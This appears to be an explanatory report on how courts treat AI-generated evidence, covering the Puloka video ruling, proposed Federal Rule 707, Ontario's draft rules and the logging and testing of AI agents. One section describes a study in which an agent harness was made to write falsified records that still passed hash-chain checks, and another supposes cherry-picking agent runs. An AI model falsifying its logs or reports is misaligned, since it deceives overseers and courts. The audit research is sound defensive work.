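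### Puloka and pixels that no camera recorded

In a Washington State murder case, the defence offered the AI output. Quimbee's *State v. Puloka* explains that Joshua Puloka had killed three people in a bar fight and argued that he fired in self-defence and did not mean to kill anyone. A bystander had filmed about ten seconds of blurred, low-resolution video on an iPhone. Criminal Legal News' *When AI Invents the Pixels* reports that a defence expert tried to improve it with Adobe Premiere Pro and the commercial program Topaz Video AI.

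Enlarging a video means adding pixels, and their values depend on the method. If two neighbouring pixels have brightness values of 10 and 200, a method called nearest neighbour doubles the row to 10, 10, 200, 200, repeating only values the camera recorded. Another method might blend them into 10, 73, 137, 200. A machine-learning program adds whatever pixels best fit the patterns in its training videos, so it could add a sharp edge or a texture that was never in front of the camera.

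The prosecution's expert, Grant Fredericks, preferred nearest neighbour interpolation because it is less likely to mislead viewers about how much detail the original contains. CaseBriefsCo's *State v. Puloka* reports that the court mainly objected because neither forensic analysts nor the defence's own expert could evaluate what Topaz had done. Greenberg Traurig's *Washington Court Rejects Novel Use of AI-Enhanced Video in Trial* adds that the parties' experts agreed the algorithms were "opaque and proprietary".

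Judge Leroy McCullough excluded the enhanced video on March 29, 2024. Duane Morris' *Artificial . . . evidence?* explains that he applied the Frye test by looking for acceptance among forensic video analysts, so the program's popularity with film-makers did not count. He also found that the video failed the state's version of Rule 702 and its rule against unfairly prejudicial evidence. Gizmodo quotes him as writing that the program used "opaque methods to represent what the AI model 'thinks' should be shown".

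Although this is only a trial order, its reasoning is sound. Film-makers want a convincing picture, and a program can provide one by inventing plausible detail. In video of a shooting, a few invented pixels could turn a shadow into a hand holding a gun. A future proponent could answer part of the objection by testing the program on known samples. They would film a scene sharply, degrade a copy until it resembles the phone footage, enhance that copy, and count the details that differ from the original.

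### Language-model output with and without an expert

Courts have so far been reluctant to rely on language-model output that nobody can explain. In the bankruptcy of the cryptocurrency lender Celsius (2023), a witness had an AI system write a 172-page valuation report in 72 hours. The judge excluded the report as unreliable. In *J.G. v. New York City Department of Education* (2024), a law firm cited ChatGPT's output on reasonable hourly rates to support its fee request, without calling an expert. The federal judge gave the output no weight, partly because the firm had not disclosed what it asked or what data the model had used. The judge in *Weber* later raised a similar complaint about an expert's Copilot calculations.

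Other rulings concern AI errors in an expert's own testimony. In *Kohls v. Ellison* (2025), Minnesota relied on the Stanford professor Jeff Hancock to defend its law against election deepfakes. Hancock had used GPT-4o to help draft his declaration, which cited two articles that did not exist. Judge Laura Provinzino excluded the whole declaration. She held that Hancock had to check the AI's output before swearing to it, though she did not object to using AI for research.

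A California magistrate judge chose a narrower remedy a few months later in *Concord Music v. Anthropic*. Anthropic's lawyers had used the company's AI model, Claude, to format a citation in an expert's declaration. The article was real, but Claude gave the wrong title and authors. The judge struck the paragraph that relied on the citation and left the rest of the declaration in place. Both remedies are defensible, since citing invented articles casts more doubt on an expert's care than citing a real one incorrectly.

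The proponents in these cases lost because they had not preserved or checked their work, and a stronger model would not have fixed that. The decisions are therefore little evidence of how accurate language models are. A court would face a different question if a party had kept the prompt, the model version and the full answer, and had an expert verify each step.

### First drafts of police reports

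Police have begun using language models to write reports. Draft One, which the body-camera maker Axon released in 2024, turns audio from an officer's camera into a draft narrative, which the officer edits and signs. Axon designed the product not to keep the first draft, and one of its managers explained publicly that storing drafts would create disclosure problems for police and prosecutors.

The missing draft matters when someone disputes a sentence. Suppose a report states that the driver reached towards his waistband, but nobody mentions this on the recording. The first draft would show whether the software invented the sentence and the officer failed to notice, or the officer added it later, perhaps from memory. Running the audio through the program again would not show which happened, because the new draft could differ from the lost one.

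California's SB 524, which took effect in January 2026, requires police to keep the first AI draft of a report for as long as they keep the official report. The official report must disclose that AI wrote all or part of it and identify the program, and the officer must sign to confirm that the facts are correct. The agency must also keep an audit trail showing who used the program and which video or audio went into it. Utah passed a narrower law in 2025 that requires a disclosure and the officer's certification.

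The California law makes it possible to compare the draft with the final report and the recording, but it does not require anyone to measure how often the software makes mistakes. A signature is weak evidence that a busy officer checked every line. The official report can also have most of its effect outside a trial, when a prosecutor decides on charges or a defendant considers a plea, so an error may influence the outcome before any judge has a reason to compare the versions.

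## Draft evidence rules and what judges and lawyers say

In both *Puloka* and *Weber*, an expert witness had used AI, so the judges could apply the tests for expert evidence, and they refused to rely on the AI outputs. In federal court, those tests may not apply if a party shows the jury an AI output without calling an expert. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules drafted Rule 707 to close this gap. It published one version in August 2025 and rewrote it in May 2026, but neither version is in force.

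### How AI output can avoid Rule 702

Rule 702 works well enough when an expert testifies. In *Jackson v. Nuvasive*, a Delaware patent case, the defendant's damages expert used two commercial tools that score how important a patent is. The court found his use of both unreliable in March 2025, according to an account in the agenda book for the May meeting of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026). He could not explain how one tool calculated its scores. With the other, he gave every factor equal weight without explaining what, for example, the number of inventors had to do with a patent's value.

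Suppose the company had instead called a paralegal who typed the patent numbers into a tool and printed the scores. She would offer no opinion of her own, so Rule 702 would not clearly apply. She could authenticate the printout under the low standard of Rule 901(b)(9), or a Rule 902(13) certificate might replace her testimony.

Daniel Capra, the committee's reporter, argued in the agenda book that no other rule fills the gap. The federal rules contain no general requirement that evidence be reliable. They set special requirements for hearsay and expert testimony, and a program's output offered on its own is neither.

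Critics of the draft, including the Justice Department, answered that judges already have enough power. Rule 403 lets a judge exclude evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice or confusion substantially outweighs its value as proof. But several appeals courts have held that a judge must assume the evidence is true when weighing that value. In *United States v. Evans* (2013), the Ninth Circuit held that a trial judge had made a legal error by excluding a birth certificate as untrustworthy. The department also pointed to Rule 611(a), which gives judges control over how parties present evidence. Capra had earlier found 25 kinds of action judges had taken under that rule, and none involved excluding evidence as unreliable.

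Capra has the better argument about what the existing rules allow. How often parties take advantage of the gap is much less clear.

### From the 2025 text to the 2026 redraft

The 2025 version was only two sentences long. After the public consultation, the committee settled on a fuller redraft, which Furman set out in his May report:

| | August 2025 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence covered | "Machine-generated evidence" that would fall under Rule 702 if a witness testified to it | The same, but only if it is "a product of artificial intelligence" |
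| Reliability test | Refers the reader to Rule 702(a)–(d) | Writes out the same four requirements |
| Expert | No requirement in the text | Ordinarily required; other proof allowed in exceptional circumstances |
| Notice to the other side | None in the text | Reasonable notice, without which the evidence is inadmissible |
| Exemption | Output of "simple scientific instruments" | Facts a judge can accept without proof, such as distances on Google Maps |
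| Definition of AI | None | A machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people |

The new wording should reassure lawyers who feared the rule would cover emails and faxes, but it may leave out important software. Andrea Roth, the Berkeley law professor who had the original idea for the rule, worried that readers would take "artificial intelligence" to exclude ordinary programs such as blood-alcohol software. She had suggested "computer-generated conclusions" instead, according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. The definition comes from a 2020 statute and is hard to apply to some familiar programs. For instance, a DNA program's likelihood ratio is not obviously a prediction, recommendation or decision.

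Capra gave the committee three options on experts. One would always require an expert to satisfy the judge that the output is reliable. Another would also require an expert to testify at trial, where the other side could cross-examine them. Members preferred the most flexible option, in which an expert must ordinarily satisfy the judge but other proof may occasionally be enough. Roth understood this to mean that the expert might not have to appear in person, since experts sometimes give their conclusions to judges in writing.

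The jury could therefore still see an AI output without hearing from a witness who can be questioned about it. The committee note accompanying the redraft acknowledges this difficulty and suggests that the opponent could present contrary data or experts, or show that the system had given inconsistent answers. It also says the judge should consider warning jurors that machine evidence can be wrong. The warning proposed in late 2025 told jurors not to assume that such evidence was reliable or unreliable merely because a machine produced it, but the 2026 version drops "or unreliable".

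### What the committee note would have judges consider

This committee note, which would guide judges but not bind them, lists five matters they would usually consider. The 2025 note already included two of them, training data and validation. The committee added the other three after the consultation, in wording very close to comments from Roth and the lawyer Robert Thies.

Judges would look at whether the system's training data is representative enough to give accurate results for the population in the case. For example, a program that learned to estimate the age of bruises from photos of light-skinned patients may be less accurate for dark-skinned patients. The party offering the output may be unable to answer this question, because companies that sell access to AI models seldom disclose their training data in detail. The 2025 note also directed judges to the information entered into the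 system. The redraft omits that sentence, though its text still requires "sufficient facts or data".

Judges would also consider whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances similar enough to those of the case. Much of the argument in *Gissantaner* was about this. The note does not explain how similar the circumstances must be, so it would give little new help to a judge faced with a DNA mixture unlike any in the validation studies.

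A judge would find out what records the system keeps, what it deletes, and whether someone can reproduce or audit the output. Cybercheck would do badly, since its founder said it did not keep the underlying data. A language model that its provider has withdrawn might do better. Nobody could rerun it, but a party who had saved the prompt, settings, model version and full answer would still have a record to audit.

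The New York City Bar Association had asked whether courts would treat language models as inherently unreliable because they don't give the same response every time. The redraft leaves that question to judges, and the note sets no limit on how much an output may vary between runs.

Two commenters wanted more detailed record-keeping. Thies suggested that the proponent identify the system's version, any settings that affect its performance, who ran it and when, and any changes made in producing the final result. Joseph Zaki, another lawyer, proposed tamper-evident records, which would show whether anyone had removed or altered an input. The committee adopted only Thies's general wording about keeping, deleting, reproducing and auditing. His longer list would be more useful to someone building a system, because it names the fields a log should contain.

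Judges would also consider whether organisations independent of the developer have evaluated the system, and whether the opposing party and outside evaluators can access it. The note gives research licences, which let outsiders test a commercial product, as an example. This standard is stricter than the one in *Gissantaner*, where it was enough that outsiders could test the software.

The opponent should also receive information about how and why the system works, comparable to what a party would disclose about a human expert. A developer may object that this would reveal trade secrets. The committee has repeatedly left that conflict to the committees on civil and criminal procedure. Capra thought judges could manage it in the meantime and cited an article by the former federal judge Paul Grimm and Professor Maura Grossman. They argue that a party who wants to use AI evidence cannot block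 all discovery about it, and they recommend disclosure under a protective order.

### Systems that nobody can explain

Nobody can fully explain why a large neural network gave a particular answer, because training automatically sets the millions or billions of numbers that determine it. Under the redraft's note, if nobody can explain a process, the judge should usually find that the proponent has not shown it to be reliable. But the proponent can overcome this by having an expert show how the system was trained and by proving, for example with validation studies, that its error rate is low. Since most modern AI is hard to explain in this way, the exception could matter more than the general rule.

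Legal scholars disagree about whether good test results are enough to admit AI evidence, and the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules included both views in its agenda book. Andrew Jurs and Scott DeVito would exclude evidence from neural networks because *Daubert* requires a judge to assess the method and not just its results. They describe a system that seemed to distinguish huskies from wolves but was really detecting snow in the background.

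Neal Feigenson and Brian Carney would accept independent testing in place of an explanation. They borrow a question from the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who ask whether a person would put more trust in an aircraft that has never flown but comes with a detailed explanation of why it is safe, or in one that has no explanation but has completed 100 flights and been carefully maintained.

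The aircraft comparison is persuasive if the next flight is like the previous 100. The husky system would pass a test on new pictures from the same source, because most of the huskies would again be standing in snow. A picture of a husky on grass would expose the fault. A low error rate is therefore good evidence for an unexplained system only if the testers deliberately included cases where a shortcut would fail. The note's requirement of validation in similar circumstances partly addresses this, but a judge would have to ask how the testers chose their samples.

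### The public consultation

The committee received more than 70 written comments and heard 13 witnesses at two hearings in January 2026. Capra counted 59 comments on Rule 707. Three supported it without reservation, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it.

The Justice Department opposed the draft, mainly as premature. It saw only a "handful of anecdotal cases" and "no real demonstrated need", and thought the vague wording would cause disputes over evidence that courts now admit without trouble. It also feared that a party might have to call two experts, one to defend the AI and another to give an opinion based on it. The department expected lawyers to choose their challenges strategically, because a ruling on a widely used tool could affect many later cases.

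Federal public defenders reported that the problem already existed. Nicole Owens, the federal defender for Idaho, wrote that investigators were presenting results from analytical tools they had not tested and could not explain. At the May meeting, she gave the example of Cellebrite, which copies the contents of phones. A plain copy may need no expert, but she argued that an AI tool does an expert's job when it infers from the copied data who worked with whom.

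The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) described the same practice, in which prosecutors call a police officer to testify that they used a tool as trained, although the officer has no idea how it works. The ACLU strongly favoured a rule but wanted it to always require an expert. It pointed out that written proof of a tool's reliability often comes from the company that sells it to the police.

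Prosecutors offer much of this evidence and defenders have to answer it, so both have an interest in the proposed rule. Of the commenters who addressed timing, 24 thought a rule was necessary now and 12 thought it premature. A few civil lawyers had never seen AI evidence offered without an expert. Their experience doesn't contradict the defenders', because the practice may be common in criminal trials and rare in civil ones. Published rulings can't show how common it is, because they mostly concern disputed evidence.

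Several opponents of the proposed rule wanted stricter control of AI evidence. The Washington Legal Foundation, a conservative legal group, warned in *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) that the text would probably encourage unreliable evidence. It argued that Rule 702's standard assumes a human witness who can be cross-examined, so a party offering computer output without an expert should have to meet a higher standard. Lawyers for Civil Justice, which represents corporations and defence lawyers, also found the text too permissive. It wanted a presumption that an expert must present any machine opinion, and objected that cautious language in a note cannot limit what the rule itself allows.

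Roth replied that the draft would not newly permit AI evidence without experts, because "the status quo already allows this." She was right about the existing law, and the draft would have added a reliability test where none clearly applied. But lawyers might still have read a rule about AI evidence offered without an expert as permission to offer more of it. The redraft largely resolves the complaint from Lawyers for Civil Justice by moving the expert requirement from the note into the rule's text.

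The American Association for Justice, the main organisation of plaintiffs' lawyers, also opposed the 2025 version. It thought "machine-generated" could cover "every type of machine imaginable", including household appliances and phones. Capra answered that the rule applied only to output that would count as expert testimony if it came from a person, but he recommended changing the term because so many lawyers had misread it.

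The plaintiffs' lawyers agreed with Lawyers for Civil Justice, often their opponents in court, that AI needs its own reliability standards. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, made the same argument, because the quality of a system's training data has no close equivalent in a human expert. Capra objected that separate standards could make the same AI output admissible when a lay witness presented it but inadmissible when an expert relied on it, or the reverse. The redraft avoids this odd result by keeping Rule 702's four requirements and putting the questions specific to AI in the note.

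### What the survey of judges measured

The Federal Judicial Center surveyed all federal district, magistrate and bankruptcy judges about deepfakes, convincing fakes made with AI, and 45%, or 931 judges, responded. Only 15 of them, or 1.6%, had encountered a claim that evidence was a deepfake. Among those who had not, 82% would require some initial evidence before looking into such a claim, and a narrow majority thought the rules should change.

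These figures are little help in judging whether Rule 707 is needed. The rule covers evidence that a party openly presents as AI output, while the survey was about allegedly faked evidence. A judge who had admitted a dozen facial recognition matches without an expert could truthfully have reported no experience of deepfakes.

The survey is also a limited measure of deepfakes in court. It counted challenges to evidence, so it would miss any fake that went unnoticed. Judges who had dealt with a deepfake may also have been more likely to respond, in which case 1.6% is too high for federal judges as a whole. Furman thought the problem might appear first in state courts, for example in family cases, and the survey did not include state judges. The Justice Department was preparing its own survey of administrative law judges, who decide matters such as benefit claims, and hoped for results in September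 2026.

The committee has also drafted a Rule 901(c) on deepfakes, which it is holding in reserve in case courts need it. An opponent would first have to present enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that someone had fabricated the item with generative AI. The proponent would then have to convince the judge that the item was more likely than not authentic, a higher standard than authentication normally requires. A witness who merely recognised the people in a video would usually no longer be enough. Elizabeth Shapiro of the Justice Department asked how an opponent could meet the first requirement if good deepfakes are undetectable. Capra conceded the difficulty but suggested that other clues could help, such as which device the file came from.

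### The delay after May 2026

On May 7, 2026 the committee decided not to publish the redraft for a second round of comments. Members agreed unanimously to discuss it with technical experts and practising lawyers at their autumn meeting. Overley (2026), in *Judiciary Panel Punts AI Rules, Mulls Judges' Survey Results*, called this a decision to "dramatically delay action". If the committee had published the redraft that summer, the rule could have taken effect on December 1, 2028. According to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026), no version could take effect for more than three years.

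The committee scheduled the meeting for October 15 in Boston, according to PRIA's *Evidence Rules Advisors Schedule Boston October Gathering* (2026). LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* explains that the accompanying symposium was to consider whether Rules 707 and 901(c) were necessary and how to word them. The project may now end without a rule. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" it amid concerns about the burden on lawyers, the slow pace of rule-making and the definition of AI.

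If the committee shelves Rule 707, judges can still ask an expert who relies on AI most of the note's questions, because Rule 702 already requires sufficient data and a reliable method. But a party that avoids calling an expert would keep its advantage.

### Rules in Ontario and the American states

Ontario is closer to adopting rules on AI evidence, though only for civil cases. A subcommittee chaired by Justice Peter Lauwers of the province's Court of Appeal consulted on proposals in 2025. The Law Commission of Ontario's *Consultation on proposals for Rules of Civil Procedure* (2025) fully supported dedicated rules. Law Times' *Toronto lawyers' org questions need for proposed Ontario civil rules changes* reports that a Toronto lawyers' organisation was more doubtful and was concerned about how the rules would interact with existing guidelines and a wider overhaul of civil procedure.

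The subcommittee then substantially amended its draft, which went to the province's attorney general. According to *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (Wilbur, 2026), a judge could require a party who acknowledges using AI to identify the system, its training data, and the inputs and prompts. The party might also have to produce evidence that the output is valid and reliable. The priority biases are unrepresentative samples and discrimination that Ontario's human rights law forbids. If a judge finds that material is AI-generated and the party did not disclose this, the material is presumed inadmissible under the draft. Lauwers expected the revised text in November 2026.

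Ontario's draft covers prompts, which the Rule 707 redraft never mentions. Lauwers gave the example of asking an AI system to compare an employee's productivity, or the employee's *lack* of productivity, with that of colleagues. The second wording invites a less favourable answer. Lawyers object that prompts can reveal their strategy and may be privileged. Under the draft, a party may keep its prompts private, but the judge may then refuse to admit the output. This seems a fair compromise, since the party can choose between secrecy and using the evidence. It also gives lawyers a reason to have a neutral prompt written and saved, which the expert in *Weber* had not done.

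The Canadian Judicial Council's 2024 guidelines on AI cover its use by judges and courts and do not set a test for evidence.

American states often model their evidence rules on the federal ones, so the federal delay may slow them too. The Utah Supreme Court Rules of Evidence Committee's *Meeting Agenda* (2025) listed state versions of Rules 707 and 901 for discussion in January 2025, months before the federal committee published its draft. Since August 2025, Louisiana law has required lawyers to use reasonable diligence to verify that evidence is authentic before they offer it. That should discourage deepfakes, but a lawyer could comply fully and still offer a genuine printout from an untested program.

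## What the standards imply for logs, repeat runs and validation

American evidence rules state what a proponent has to prove, but none lists the fields that a log must contain. Judges have sometimes ordered particular records or rejected evidence that came without them, and engineers have to infer the rest. The table below labels each requirement by its source. "Rule" means the text of a rule requires it. "Case" means a court ordered it, or discounted evidence partly because it was missing, though other courts need not follow. "Inferred" means no rule or ruling cited here requires it in general, but a proponent would struggle to meet the legal test without it.

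### From each legal test to a record or a test

| Legal test | Record or test | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 702(b), sufficient facts or data | Enough relevant data to support the output | Rule |
| Rule 702(b) | The question put to a chatbot and the data it used | Case: *J.G.* |
| Rule 702(b) | A copy of every input, with a count of anything missing | Inferred |
| Rule 702(c), reliable methods | Proof that the method is more likely than not reliable | Rule |
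| Rule 702(c) | Validation for the laboratory that produced the data | Case: the Hillary prosecution |
| Rule 702(c) | Error rates for each type of input | Inferred |
| Rule 702(d), reliable application | Proof that people applied the method reliably in this case | Rule |
| Rule 702(d) | Software version on every report, and the machine's calibration papers | Case: *Chun* |
| Rule 702(d) | Settings, and the results of every repeat run | Inferred |
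| Authentication | A witness or certificate showing what the item is | Rule |
| Authentication | Hashes, and timestamps from an outside service | Inferred |
| Disclosure | An expert's opinions and the reasons for them | Rule |
| Disclosure | The program's name, version and performance measures | Case: *Miles* |
| Disclosure | Source code, bug reports and change records, if the defence shows a particularised need | Case: *Pickett* |
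| Disclosure | A working copy that the opponent can run | Inferred |

A saved copy of the inputs shows what the program read, but item (b) of *Rule 702. Testimony by Expert Witnesses* (Federal Rules of Evidence, 2023) also requires that the data be sufficient. The log should therefore record how the data was selected and what failed to load. If a bank exports 14,200 payments and the program reads only 13,950, the log should include both counts and the reason for the gap.

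Tests on cases with known answers address item (c). For (d), someone has to compare the case in court with those tests, and software can do part of this automatically. For example, a face-matching program could record that an image from a camera has a lower resolution than any image it was tested on. The judge would then know from the start that the case falls outside the tested range.

A person who certifies a log under the Federal Rules of Evidence's *Rule 902. Evidence That Is Self-Authenticating* needs some basis for trusting the process that produced it. A simple test is to make the system perform a known series of actions, including a few that fail, and check that every one appears in the log.

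Disclosure duties affect how long a system keeps its records. In federal civil cases, most hired experts must provide a report that includes the facts and data they considered. Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge can act against a party that loses electronic information it should have preserved for a lawsuit, if the party didn't take reasonable steps to preserve it and the information can't be replaced. The duty to preserve begins when the party can reasonably expect litigation, which may be months before anyone sues. A system that deletes its logs after 30 days therefore needs a way for staff to stop the deletion.

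### An AI agent's fraud report

In this invented example, a company suspects its former bookkeeper of paying suppliers that don't exist. It hires an accounting firm that uses an AI agent, a language model that can search files and call other programs. The agent works through 36 monthly bank statements containing 14,200 payments and can also search the company's invoices and a public register of companies. It reports 37 payments, totaling $412,000, as probably fraudulent. The company sues the bookkeeper, and an accountant from the firm presents the report in court.

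| What the firm should keep | What it could help settle |
|---|---|
| The 36 statements as received, with a hash of each file | Whether the agent read what the bank issued |
| The dated model version, and the versions of the agent software and the program that reads the statements | Whether a known fault affected this run |
| The full instructions, including any that the firm's software adds | Whether the wording invited accusations |
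| Settings, such as temperature, seed and the limit on steps | Whether the agent stopped before the last statement |
| Retrieved invoices and register entries, as they stood that day | Whether someone added an invoice later |
| Every tool call, with the exact search terms and the result | Whether the agent looked for the right supplier |
| Intermediate outputs, such as a first list of 52 payments | Why 15 payments dropped off the list |
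| Human edits, with the name, time and reason | Who changed "possibly" to "probably" |
| Access history | Who could have altered the files |

Suppose one of the 37 payments is $9,800 to Brenford Supply Ltd, which the report lists as a nonexistent company. The log of tool calls shows that the agent searched the register for "Brenford Supplies Ltd". The defence's accountant searches for the correct name and finds a company registered in 2016. She has refuted the accusation without access to the model, its code or any explanation of how it works.

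The firm should also keep the model's written reasoning, although it may not show how the model reached its answer.

These records allow three kinds of rerun, each useful for a different purpose:

- For an exact replay, the firm needs the same model, software, settings, seed and type of chip. *AUDITA* (2026), a proposed system for tracing harm caused by groups of AI agents, includes the seed and a hash of the model in its records. The hash lets an expert confirm that a stored model is the one that ran.
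- For a playback, an expert feeds the model's recorded answers into the agent software in place of a live model. This works even after the provider has withdrawn the model. It can show that the software carried those answers into the report correctly, but it can't test the answers themselves.
- For fresh runs, the expert gives the agent the same task many times and counts how often it flags each payment. A payment that it flags in 98 of 100 runs is a more stable finding than one it flags in 55, though a consistent result can still be wrong.

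The bookkeeper's expert could also rewrite the instructions neutrally, or add payments to suppliers known to be honest and see how many the agent flags. She should ask how many times the firm ran the agent before getting this report. If the agent has a 5% chance of flagging a particular honest payment in any one run, it has a 40% chance of flagging it at least once in ten runs (1 − 0.95¹⁰). A firm that ran the agent ten times and kept only the most incriminating report could present an accurate log of that run and still mislead the court. The model provider's bills might show that the other nine runs took place.

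### Hash chains and trusted timestamps

A log helps only if the other side can trust that nobody rewrote it after the dispute began. In a hash chain, each entry's hash also covers the hash of the entry before it. If H is the hash function:

h₁ = H(starting value, 1, entry 1)

h₂ = H(h₁, 2, entry 2)

h₃ = H(h₂, 3, entry 3)

*aiAuthZ* (2026) presents a design for a separate server that controls which tools an agent may use. The server builds its log this way, using the standard hash function SHA-256. If someone edits entry 2, its recalculated hash no longer matches the stored one. If someone deletes the entry, the numbering has a gap and entry 3 no longer links to the entry before it.

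A person who controls the whole log can defeat this check by editing entry 2 and recalculating every later hash. The operator can guard against that by regularly sending the latest hash to an outsider. Each hash depends on all the earlier entries, so if anyone later changes one of them, the recalculated hash won't match the outsider's copy.

A trusted timestamping service provides an outside record of this kind. The firm sends it the hash but not the log, so the service never sees the bank records. The service adds the time, signs the hash and time together with a secret key, and returns the result. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. If the company sues in June, a timestamp from March 3 can prove that the log already existed in that form on that date.

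The timestamp does not prove that the entries were true, or that someone wrote them on March 3 rather than in February. The firm could also timestamp two different versions and later produce whichever suited it. Requiring the firm to publish each hash on a list that outsiders monitor would make this harder.

*A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026), a proposal to record such hashes on a blockchain, claims only to prove existence and integrity. It notes that an append-only log run by the same organisation "does not, by itself, remove the operator from the trust model". A blockchain is one way to involve an outsider, but a timestamping service can do much the same job. In court, either would mainly help authenticate the log, and neither is evidence that the agent was right about the bookkeeper.

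### What a sealed log can leave out

Hash chains protect only the entries that someone wrote. An agent's harness, the program that runs it and passes messages between the model and its tools, usually writes the only record of those messages. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined sixteen agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the harness. A language model assessed the frameworks, and a second company's model agreed with it on fifteen of the sixteen.

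They then added a hash chain to one coding agent and made the agent write false records. In fourteen runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another fourteen it added a sentence the model never produced. The hash chain passed verification all 28 times because the entries were already false when they were written.

Records can also be incomplete by accident. SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, rejects any model reply that contains several tool calls, and it saves neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of 28 unmodified runs, 19 had gaps for this reason or one similar to it, although the saved records looked complete.

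Careful reading did not reliably expose such problems. When Dai and colleagues changed one item in each of 115 records, one of the better AI readers spotted 49% of the altered copies and wrongly suspected 5% of the originals. Human readers, by majority vote of three, spotted 37% and wrongly suspected 10%. It worked far better to compare the log with a second one, kept outside the harness, that recorded the messages to and from the model. This exposed 64 of 66 alterations, with no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. All the tests involved coding tasks, and the researchers made the alterations themselves, so the results may not carry over fully to an accounting firm trying to conceal something.

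Dai and colleagues call a record backed only by its own writer "hearsay". The term is an analogy, since machine output is not hearsay under the federal rules, but their remedy, a second source, fits the courts' experience well. Fujitsu's separate audit store could have shown that Horizon had duplicated an entry. The accounting firm has several possible second sources, including the bank's own copies of the statements and the model provider's records of each call. In one set of runs, the provider's stored copies matched the researchers' outside log exactly.

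Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, explains how to decide in advance which records a claim needs. The claim must specify the policy and its version, the actions and dates it covers, the records and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. Zhao's main example is a firm that says a person approves every external email its agent sends. A checkable version of this claim covers emails with attachments sent in March, and requires a person to first approve the recipient and the exact file through a separate authorisation server.

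In this constructed example, one email has matching entries in the agent's log, the authorisation server's log and the mail gateway's log, so it complies. The agent recorded that the user clicked "confirm" in a chat window for a second email, but the server's complete log contains no approval, so this email alone disproves the firm's claim. The firm lost the server's log for a third email, so nobody can tell whether that email complied. The gateway's log also contains a fourth email that is missing from the agent's log, even though the agent's log is signed and passes its hash check.

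One well-documented exception can disprove a claim about every action an agent took, but supporting that claim requires evidence that no action went unrecorded. Zhao proves this formally under stated assumptions, including that the independent record is accurate. A proponent who tells a court "the agent's log is complete" therefore needs a record that neither the agent nor its operators wrote. A proponent who claims only that the agent searched for a particular company on a particular day needs much less evidence.

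### How many tests an error rate needs

Good logs can show what an agent did in one case, but Rule 702(c) also requires a reliable method, and courts usually look at error rates. If a system's true error rate is p, the chance that it makes no errors in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

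For example, the 84 unaltered records on which Dai and colleagues had no false alarms support a false-alarm rate below about 3.6%. To support a rate below 0.005%, the figure that the Third Circuit cited in *Anderson*, a tester needs 3 / 0.00005 = 60,000 error-free tests. Any errors raise the number:

| Errors found | 95% upper bound | Tests needed to support a rate below 0.005% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 60,000 |
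| 1 | 4.7/n | about 95,000 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | about 126,000 |

No rule sets a maximum error rate, so the number of tests worth running depends on the claim. In the bookkeeper's case, an agent that wrongly flags one honest payment in 1,000 would flag about 14 honest payments among the 14,200, and the report lists only 37. If the rate were one in 20,000, the expected number of wrong flags would be less than one.

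The formula also assumes independent tests. If the developer tests the agent on 60,000 payments from only six companies, the evidence is closer to six tests than to 60,000. An agent that misunderstands how one kind of business pays its suppliers may repeat that mistake thousands of times or never make it. The study behind the *Anderson* figure has a milder form of this problem, because its comparisons involved only 101 evidence genotypes. A fault that affects 3% of mixtures would have about a 5% chance of being absent from all 101.

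### Matching the case and testing again after an update

If only 300 of 60,000 error-free tests involved businesses that pay many suppliers in cash, the upper bound on the error rate for those businesses is 1%, not 0.005%. A developer should record the characteristics of each test case so that an expert can pick out the ones that resemble the dispute. The draft note to Rule 707 that Furman reported also lists "function creep", the use of a system for a purpose nobody intended, as a problem with AI evidence. For example, testing an agent on duplicate invoices does not show that it can recognise an invented supplier.

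The test should also cover the whole system that produced the evidence. The accounting firm's result depends on the model, the program that reads the statements, the search tools, the instructions and the accountant's edits. A provider's published score for the model alone leaves out most of these.

An error rate measured before an update may not apply to the new version. The quickest check is to run some old test cases through both versions and compare the conclusions. Suppose the old version passed 60,000 tests and the new one reaches the same conclusions on a random 3,000 of them. By the same formula, the update has probably changed fewer than 0.1% of conclusions. The new version's error rate could therefore be as high as about 0.105%, which is 21 times the old bound. To support the original claim again, the developer would have to rerun nearly the whole set.

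A small change to the instructions counts as an update for this purpose, because it can alter every answer. An unannounced change to a hosted model also counts, and a company may notice one if it runs its fixed set of test questions every day.

### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 does require logs, though only for systems that it classes as high-risk. Three articles divide the work between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it:

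| Article | Who has to act | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider, when designing the system | Make the system able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs it controls for an appropriate period, at least six months |
| 26(6) | Deployer | Keep the logs it controls for an appropriate period, at least six months |

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires logs to cover events relevant to spotting risks or substantial changes to the system, monitoring it after it goes on sale, and monitoring its operation. These are regulators' purposes, and the article does not mention the instructions, model version or intermediate outputs that a party in a lawsuit would want, although good logging for regulators' purposes would often capture some of them.

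The EU AI Act is more specific about systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical traits. Their logs must at least show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, the input that led to a match, and who verified the result. This minimum doesn't include the software version, the other candidates or what the similarity scores meant, all of which a New Jersey court ordered disclosed in *Miles*.

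Providers must keep logs for at least six months (activemind.legal, *Article 19*), and so must deployers (European Commission, *Article 26*). Other EU or national laws, especially on data protection, can change this period. Banks and other financial institutions keep their logs with the records that financial services law already requires, so they may have to keep them longer.

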